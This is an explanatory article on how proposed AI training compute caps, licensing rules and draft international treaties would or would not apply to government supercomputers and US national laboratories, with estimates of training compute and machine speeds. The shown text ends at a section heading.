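# Government supercomputers and national laboratories under proposed AI training compute caps

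## Government AI computing and how compute rules work

A compute cap is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone from training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation, or from running a computing cluster above a set size. Milder proposals would allow large training runs but require developers to report them or apply for a license. Drafters usually have private companies in mind, but governments also have machines that can train large models. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, defense and intelligence agencies have secret networks, and several countries fund national AI models. Whether a cap would cover any of these depends on how its drafters define a developer, a training run and a cluster, and on what legal authority they have over a government.

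### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP in print. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

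The same amount of training compute can take months or weeks to perform, depending on the size of the cluster. NVIDIA's H100 chip, a common reference point, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of 10,000 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Training runs achieve only a share of the peak, called utilization, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the cluster would need about 293 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 29 days at the same utilization.

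Speed also depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits each number takes up. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI training often needs 16 or fewer, so a supercomputer's speed can be much higher for training a language model than for simulating a nuclear explosion.

There is no agreed standard for what to count as training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. The EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters for a laboratory that adapts an existing model to chemistry or physics, because its own work may add nothing to a count that covers only pre-training.

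Regulators want to know what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it, and they use compute as a proxy. Researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably as its developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These relationships are known as scaling laws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds some practical reasons for using compute. Every developer needs it, can estimate it in advance, and can have it verified afterwards. The largest runs also cost so much that a high threshold exempts small companies and academic researchers. National laboratories don't fit neatly into this division, because they are research institutions with larger machines than most universities could afford.

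Training compute predicts a model's error more reliably than its concrete abilities. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. The article cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken sixteen times as much at the start.

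Compute rules can also miss small specialized models. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute than a leading language model. Researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for poisons and got tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, accounted for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. The gap matters more for national laboratories than for most AI companies, because specialized scientific models are much of what DOE now wants its laboratories to build.

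The article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This approach suits reporting rules well but caps rather badly, because a cap stops a training run based on its compute alone.

### Reporting, licensing and caps

Under a reporting threshold, such as the one in the 2023 order, a developer must disclose a run that exceeds a stated size but does not need approval. A licensing threshold requires approval before training starts. One proposed US bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require developers of smaller models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of larger ones to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit. A cap forbids runs above a stated size, sometimes with narrow exceptions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites one such exception for a multinational consortium working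 on AI safety.

Governments have different reasons to resist reporting and licensing rules. A report could reveal a secret program. A licensing rule lets an outside body block state research, and if the licensing office belongs to the same government, one agency has to regulate another.

Rules also differ in what they measure. A rule on training runs counts FLOP and is usually developer-based, meaning that its duties fall on whoever trains the model. A rule on clusters counts chips or FLOP/s and most naturally applies to whoever owns or operates the machine. One rule could therefore cover a government computer that the other does not. A weapons-simulation machine that has never trained a model could exceed a cluster limit on its first day, while a rule on training runs would not apply to it until somebody used it for a large enough run. Conversely, a modest cluster could stay under a cluster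 limit and still exceed a limit on training compute by running for long enough.

Regulators can also put duties on sellers of computing time. The 2023 order directed officials to make US cloud providers check and report on certain foreign customers. This approach matters to governments when an agency rents its machines from a company.

### Four kinds of government computing

DOE's Office of Science funds supercomputers for open research. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois has Aurora, one of the first exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. According to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*, Argonne's six user facilities, which include its supercomputers, together support nearly 8,000 researchers a year from universities, industry, government and abroad. Companies also help supply the machines.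 In October 2025, Argonne announced a partnership with NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle to deliver DOE's largest AI supercomputer.

The weapons laboratories answer to a separate part of the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Lawrence Livermore in California is a design laboratory responsible for the safety and reliability of the explosive part of nuclear weapons, according to the department's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* page. Its computers exist largely for that work. Los Alamos in New Mexico is also a design laboratory. NNSA is having the manufacturers HPE and NVIDIA build two supercomputers there, Bennet (2026) reported in July in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

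Defense and intelligence agencies also compute on classified networks. Some of this capacity is in classified cloud regions, which are data centers that a commercial provider runs for secret government work and keeps off the public internet. A company may own the hardware in these regions, but the government controls what runs on it and who may know about that work.

The remaining kind of government AI computing is publicly funded national capacity. In a sovereign AI program, a state pays for a national model or for computers on which domestic researchers and firms can train their own. A ministry, a public university, a state institute or a private company with a grant may do the training, and a rule that covers one of these may not cover another.

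### Who owns and runs a US national laboratory

The government owns all 17 of DOE's national laboratories but runs only one with its own staff, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). The other 16 are contractor-operated, meaning that a company, university or consortium runs the site under what DOE calls a management and operating contract. *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, by Brian Anderson, then NETL's director, explains the distinction.

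The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The Army engineers in charge of the atomic bomb project lacked the physicists and manufacturing experts they needed, so they hired universities and industrial firms to run the sites. Congress kept the model when it created the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, in 1946. DOE is still the only agency that uses this form of contract, according to its *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), and contractors carry out most of its mission.

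Limited liability companies operate all four of the laboratories that matter most for large-scale computing. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists these companies and their members. Its contract end dates for Argonne and Livermore do not reflect the extensions that the University of Chicago and the University of California have announced, so the table below uses the later dates.

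| Laboratory | DOE office | Operator | Members of the operator | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne, LLC | University of Chicago | September 2031 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle, LLC | University of Tennessee, Battelle Memorial Institute | March 2030 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | Bechtel, University of California, BWXT, Amentum | September 2031, with a one-year option |
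| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security, LLC | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | October 2028 |

The body that starts a training job on a federal supercomputer may legally be a company. At Oak Ridge, for example, a model might be trained by an employee of UT-Battelle, the company that operates the government laboratory there, toward goals that DOE has set. Under a developer-based rule, the developer could be the operator, the department that ordered the work, or a visiting researcher with an allocation of machine time. The Regents of the University of California, a state body rather than a company, run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory directly, so a rule that binds only "companies" might cover Oak Ridge but not Berkeley.

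How separate the operators are from the government is debatable. In *United States v. New Mexico*, a 1982 state tax case, the Supreme Court described DOE's contractors as having "substantial autonomy" in their operations, subject to the government's general direction. In a guide, DOE interprets the decision to mean that the contractors have some features of agents but are not its agents. But the guide also quotes a 1951 report in which the Atomic Energy Commission compared its contractors to a company's branch offices, and the commission insisted on full access to information and whatever control it thought necessary. Because the 1982 case was about taxes, it does not settle whether a compute rule binds UT-Battelle, and a court could find support for either view.

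### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' role in AI has grown quickly since November 24, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Genesis Mission is a DOE-led program to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy (2025) said it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order directs the Secretary of Energy to set up a platform that joins laboratory supercomputers to secure cloud systems "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a finished model). The platform must also offer foundation models (broadly trained models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences. The Secretary had 90 days to list available computing resources, including those of industry partners, and 270 days to try to demonstrate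 a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. The Secretary must also report to the President each year on six matters, which include the platform's capabilities, partnerships and research results but not the size of its training runs.

DOE published 26 scientific challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Funding followed in July, when the department announced its first 278 projects at a summit in Washington. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, cited more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. By then the mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 private companies. Microsoft, a member, promised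 $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits, so some of the work will run on machines that no government owns.

In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists among the larger awards a simulated copy of a fusion device and a database of RNA structures for training biological models ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). These awards fund research projects and average about $13 million each, and nothing in the list suggests a training run on the scale of those at the leading AI companies. DOE's ambitions may be larger, since Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has called for a new generation of AI supercomputers and says the program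 should be judged partly on whether it produces frontier models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

After a year, the program had projects and partners, but its central platform was unfinished. In September 2026, the Department of Energy's page on *The Genesis Mission* (2025) still described the platform as something the mission "is building". In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil denied reports that the Office of Science was diverting research funds to the mission. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that he had also been asking Congress for more money for months.

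### What decides whether a rule reaches a government

Four questions settle whether a given compute rule would apply to a program like this one.

1. Who is bound? A rule may name companies, "persons", developers or owners of clusters, and a contractor-operated laboratory can fall on either side of each definition.
2. What is counted? The answer depends on whether the rule measures FLOP or FLOP/s, at what numerical precision, and whether fine-tuning adds to the total.
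3. Which machines are covered? Drafters may exempt scientific research or national security, and may or may not have thought about a commercial cloud that does secret work.
4. What can make a government comply? Congress can bind federal agencies by statute. US states generally cannot regulate the federal government directly, a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity, unless Congress consents through a waiver of sovereign immunity. Between countries, a cap would need a treaty, and some way to check on machines that their owners want to keep secret.

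## What compute-cap and licensing proposals say about government training

No government has adopted a compute cap. The proposals are draft treaties, sample policies and bills. Most come from researchers and advocacy groups who want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The proposals differ widely in how they treat governments that train their own models.

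### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and the others concentrate on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with the lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and the plan *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. The appendixes to Aguirre's essay contain sample rules for his cap.

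| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training regulated above | Limits on speed | Binds the state itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, in express words |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | Ban on running a model above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; permission needed for clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Sample US steps address companies; the prohibited tier covers any model |
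| A Narrow Path | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (license) | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; license above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | The thresholds alone do not settle it |
| Building the Pause Button | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | The threshold alone does not settle it |

Koopmanschap and Barten classify Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a licensing rule, but in his appendix he asks companies only to register runs above it. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to running a model, so a government could own a faster machine without violating the limit.

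The cap's level determines which public programs it would affect. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100 chips could reach that cap in about three days. A cap that low would stop even fairly modest national models, while only a very large state project would come near a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

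The proposals also count compute differently when a laboratory adapts someone else's model. Scher and colleagues treat any further training of a model that predates the treaty as a separate run with its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. A laboratory could therefore adapt gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as long as its own work stayed under that limit. Aguirre adds the compute used for the original training, fine-tuning and data preparation into one total. By that count, even a little fine-tuning of a model that had already taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model above the registration threshold.

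### A draft treaty that binds governments directly

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that works on the risks of superintelligence. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. In Article IV of their draft agreement, each member state promises "to not conduct" training runs above the thresholds and "to not permit" any entity in its jurisdiction to conduct them.

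If a country promises neither to conduct nor to permit oversized training runs, nobody has to decide whether a contractor-operated laboratory is part of the government. Suppose UT-Battelle trained an oversized model at Oak Ridge. The United States would have conducted the run if the company counted as an arm of DOE, or permitted it if the company counted as an independent business, and would be in breach either way. The same reasoning covers a visiting researcher or a University of California employee at Berkeley.

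Arms control treaties have long limited what governments may do. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Where a treaty also affects private industry, the state usually passes a law to bind companies. Congress did this for chemical weapons in 1998, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. A compute treaty on this model would bind the U.S. government, including DOE, from the day it took effect, while a later statute would bind private developers.

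The draft also regulates hardware, regardless of its use. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory, and its examples include "every supercomputer". An exascale machine such as Argonne's Aurora far exceeds this threshold. Even at 64-bit precision, 10¹⁸ operations per second is about 63 times the 16-bit speed of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that they want to monitor any cluster of this size whose chips could be configured for AI. Computers used for weapons simulations would therefore need monitoring too.

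Under Article V, states would have 120 days to place all such clusters in declared facilities. They would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are. States would aim to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware, though the drafters concede that this is not strictly necessary. Such separation would be awkward for a laboratory that runs simulations and AI in the same building.

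Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would need advance approval. The state would have to report all training code and data to the inspectorate and give its staff supervised access. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectorate could also demand copies of the model, including the finished version.

If Lawrence Livermore wanted to train a model of this size on weapons data, a Chinese official could refuse permission. Scher and colleagues expect some training data to be classified, and they propose access logs and protections against copying. NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, seems very unlikely to accept these safeguards for bomb designs. US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as restricted by default since 1946, as the drafters note in a different context. The laboratory would probably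 have to keep its weapons models below 10²² FLOP, or the United States would have to negotiate an exception.

Article IV(4) of the draft allows the inspectorate to authorize exceptions, including runs above the cap, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. Exceptions depend on what a model is for, not on who trains it, so a national laboratory could request one for a fusion model on the same terms as a company. The draft contains no general exemption for government, military or scientific training.

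Article VIII is more favorable to the laboratories, because it permits and encourages research on particular applications such as materials science, climate modeling and drug discovery. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. States could not conduct, fund, procure or host prohibited research. A government could therefore break the treaty by paying a company to develop a forbidden training method.

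Article VII(5) comes closest to a military exception. Inspectors would adapt their methods to each site's sensitivity, so a sensitive facility could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. In their notes, Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, but they insist that somebody must still verify that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work. If the inspectorate could not get enough assurance, Article VII(3) would require the site to power off its AI hardware, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

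Whether monitors could do this without learning military secrets is an open technical problem. The drafters describe research on verifying AI computation as "nascent". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that methods able to withstand deliberate cheating are especially necessary if an agreement has no exemption for military AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could lose support if countries saw different rules for different sites as unfair.

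The draft has a weakness in how it handles undeclared government sites, and its notes on military data centers do not resolve it. Article X allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. But each challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The other would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, all of which the draft provides for.

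No court could force a government to comply, so other states would use diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, act to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### From companies to "any model" in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre proposes domestic action before a treaty. In his example, the US executive branch first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. Within about a year, companies operating in the country would also have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a federal agency.

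Read literally, these steps would apply to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which companies operate, but not to Berkeley or the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Aguirre meant them as an illustration and probably didn't intend this division, but a regulation that copied the wording would create it.

Aguirre's hardware rules would apply more widely, requiring manufacturers that operate in the United States or do business with its government to build controls into their AI chips. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would receive data on the machine's activity and requests for more computation. The main text of Keep the Future Human describes a version in which the governor licenses a fixed amount of training or running time, after which the user needs new permission.

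The legal duty here falls on the chipmaker, but the rule could still constrain government computers without naming the government. A DOE supercomputer built with these chips would need the same permissions as a private data center unless the manufacturer made a special version for the government. Aguirre's proposal would also require the "custodian" of the hardware to report its total computation, and that word could cover a federal department as well as a cloud company.

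At the international stage, participating countries would agree on computation limits that take legal force within their borders. Aguirre's appendix also sorts AI systems into risk tiers. In the middle tiers, developers must register or get a safety plan approved by the national authority "with jurisdiction over the developer". That authority is usually clear for a company but less so for DOE, since a department may not answer to another agency's licensing office. The top tier avoids this problem by prohibiting "any model" above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference until there is an international agreement to lift the cap. That prohibition applies regardless of owner or developer, though somebody would still need the power to enforce it against a government.

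### Licenses and hidden sites

*A Narrow Path* relies more heavily on licensing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its measures include licenses for developers or users, prior approval of training, on-site inspectors and kill switches. National regulators would have some independence from political decision-making and could shut down training runs or whole projects and permanently revoke licenses.

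An independent regulator could more easily refuse a ministry a license than an office that reports to the same minister could. It would still need access to classified sites and a statute that covers public bodies. The plan also regulates computing speed above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a tenth of the speed of an exascale supercomputer. If public owners needed licenses on the same terms as private ones, DOE would have to apply for licenses for its largest machines before anyone trained a model on them.

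*Building the Pause Button* caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, with no licensing tier below the cap. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its measures include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, challenge inspections, limits on chip production and export controls. They find none of the measures for detecting hidden facilities that they list for other proposals, such as satellite surveillance, electricity monitoring and whistleblower protection. Aguirre's plan also lacks these measures.

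This omission matters more for governments than for companies, because a state has more ways to hide a data center. It can classify a site, keep its records secret and deny other countries the right to fly overhead. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding the site. A cluster at the low end of that range could reach the *Pause Button* cap in about a month.

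The satellite figure rests on a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. The estimates also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main difficulty when the suspected violator is a government.

### The Miotti–Wasil treaty and MAGIC

An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also addresses states. Its main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Countries that join would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware to international authorities and negotiate to create an agency to enforce the cap. The preamble treats competition between countries and between corporations as the same kind of problem.

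It is looser in most respects than the text by Scher and colleagues. It leaves "large concentrations" of hardware undefined, so a government could argue that a particular supercomputer did not count. Scher and colleagues removed most of that discretion by setting the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents and naming supercomputers as an example.

Miotti also co-wrote *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) with Hausenloy and Dennis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.) The paper proposes a single international body with the exclusive right to train models above the cap, which it suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. All other training above that level would be illegal, whether by a DOE laboratory or by OpenAI, and the United States could take part in the largest runs only through the consortium.

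MAGIC is the clearest example of a proposal that exempts a public institution because of what it is. However, the exemption covers an international body and does not allow any individual government to continue training alone. The Miotti–Wasil treaty does not include this exemption, even though the two proposals share an author and appeared within a month of each other. A country could therefore sign a treaty like Miotti–Wasil without agreeing to the consortium.

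*Taking control* (2023) proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom first impose national compute caps. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty for a global moratorium, and MAGIC would enforce the global cap. Signatories would have to demonstrate their compliance to MAGIC. At the national stage, the paper describes the government mainly as the monitor of AI development, a role it calls feasible because only a few data centers are powerful enough. If that first national law covered only companies, a government could go on training above the cap until the treaty took effect.

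### Plan A

The most recent major proposal limits what models can do instead of capping compute. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

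*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that each side could audit. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train models there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise together and at the same rate.

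The plan's training rules mention companies, but its chip rules apply much more broadly. If the plan covers nearly all chips, it must cover most chips in government laboratories. A national laboratory could then train a model only at an audited site, and presumably under the same ceiling. The description doesn't discuss classified simulation machines, whose owners would have strong reasons to keep Chinese auditors out.

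Plan A would also leave most regulation to national governments rather than a single global regulator, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what was happening. To discourage either side from leaving the deal, computing capacity built afterwards might have kill switches controlled by the rival, or be located in third countries where the rival could destroy it without starting a war. Giving China a kill switch for a new supercomputer at Los Alamos would be a far greater concession than allowing inspections.

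The plan's risk estimates allow for the possibility that governments will cheat. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves some for a secret state program. A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by one of the plan's authors, quotes a narrower estimate for a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal. It could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of discovery, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be a very large cluster by the standards of any proposal in the table.

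The follow-up also explains why Plan A has no fixed compute cap. The plan's authors worry that better algorithms would spread to secret projects, whereas computing capacity would not, so they let the supervised projects grow and restrict algorithmic progress instead. They would like somebody to work out variants of the plan, including one that mainly limits compute, which the follow-up's author thinks would be easier to enforce. The plan's authors are also especially uncertain about how US domestic regulation should work, which leaves open how the law would bind DOE to a deal the president had signed.

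### US bills and the state's own training

US bills regulate developers, as the permit rule in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 does. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy (DOE) before deployment. DOE would then evaluate private companies' models while its own laboratories trained models for science and weapons work. If a laboratory operator such as UT-Battelle counted as a developer, DOE would also be evaluating work it had commissioned.

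A bill that regulates a "developer" or "person" leaves unclear whether federal agencies must comply. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government unless something in the law indicates otherwise. A bill that regulates persons could therefore apply more easily to the laboratories' operators than to DOE, though the operators might argue that they were doing the government's work under its direction. To avoid that dispute, a bill would have to name federal agencies and their contractors.

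Other recent proposals also give the government the role of evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading AI developer's blueprint, released the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The company wants Congress to write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. It also wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. If Congress copied the states' definitions of a developer unchanged, any ambiguity in them about public laboratories would carry over into federal law.

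Treaty proposals generally bind states and domestic proposals generally bind companies, but both groups have exceptions. Scher and colleagues explicitly bind the state's own conduct, and Miotti and Wasil make states the parties to a ban. Plan A is also an international deal, but its training rules cover companies, and it applies to governments mainly through its provisions on their chips. Among the domestic texts, Aguirre's first steps address only companies, but his chip controls would work in government computers as well as private ones.

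The contrast matters most if national rules come first, as Aguirre and *Taking control* propose. Companies would face the cap immediately, while federal agencies might be free to exceed it until Congress extended the law to them or a treaty took effect. A company that wanted to continue a forbidden run would then have a reason to offer to do it under a government contract.

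## Counting AI training on scientific supercomputers

The US government already owns supercomputers that could exceed the lowest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, within days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same machines months, but a system planned for Argonne could finish one in about two weeks. These estimates depend heavily on what regulators count, and drafters of compute rules count differently.

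### Two estimates of training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, calls these the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches.

The parameter-based estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

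Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

The hardware-based estimate is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

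DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly entering all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and place the model well above a 10²⁵ threshold.

DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on NVIDIA's H800, which has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. At that speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so utilization was about 35 percent. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was about 17 percent, so a utilization figure means little without the precision used to calculate it.

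Erben and colleagues suggest that inspectors could verify the totals developers declare by comparing the hardware estimate with the one from the parameter formula. At a national laboratory, the hardware estimate is probably easier to check, because computing centers keep records of how much machine time each project uses. The parameter formula also fits many scientific models poorly. A model that predicts the weather on a grid, for example, may use the same parameter thousands of times for one input.

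Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. The equivalent step at a laboratory is allocating machine time to a project, which happens before the project starts.

### Why the Top500 understates training speed

The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, measures how fast each machine solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Physicists often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so they can use 16-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory. Modern chips also have special circuits for multiplying large grids of these numbers.

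Frontier, at Oak Ridge, scored about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the Top500 test. It was built with 37,632 AMD graphics processors (GPUs), which AMD rates at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, for a combined peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁹. That is more than ten times the Top500 score. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, has 44,544 newer AMD chips rated at about 981 trillion each. Its 16-bit peak is 4.4 × 10¹⁹, or 24 times its Top500 score of 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

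Part of this gap comes from comparing a theoretical peak with a measured speed. At 35 percent utilization, El Capitan would train a model at about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is still eight times its Top500 score.

Vendors of AI machines tend to err in the other direction and advertise speeds at very low precision. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives a combined speed of up to 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for Solstice and Equinox, the two systems planned for Argonne. Solstice would have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000, which works out to 20 quadrillion operations per second per chip. This matches NVIDIA's rating for the GB200 version of Blackwell at 4-bit precision with sparsity, which doubles peak speed by skipping values that are set to zero. Developers rarely train large models this way.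 At 16 bits without sparsity, the same chip is an eighth as fast, which gives Solstice a peak of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Machine | AI chips | Top500 score (64-bit) | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 8-bit peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 37,632 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Not supported |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
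| Equinox (planned) | 10,000 | None | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | None | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²¹ |

All speeds are in operations per second. Frontier's older chips process 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones. The figures for the Argonne machines assume GB200 chips because DOE has announced the number of GPUs but no peak speeds.

### How long each machine would take

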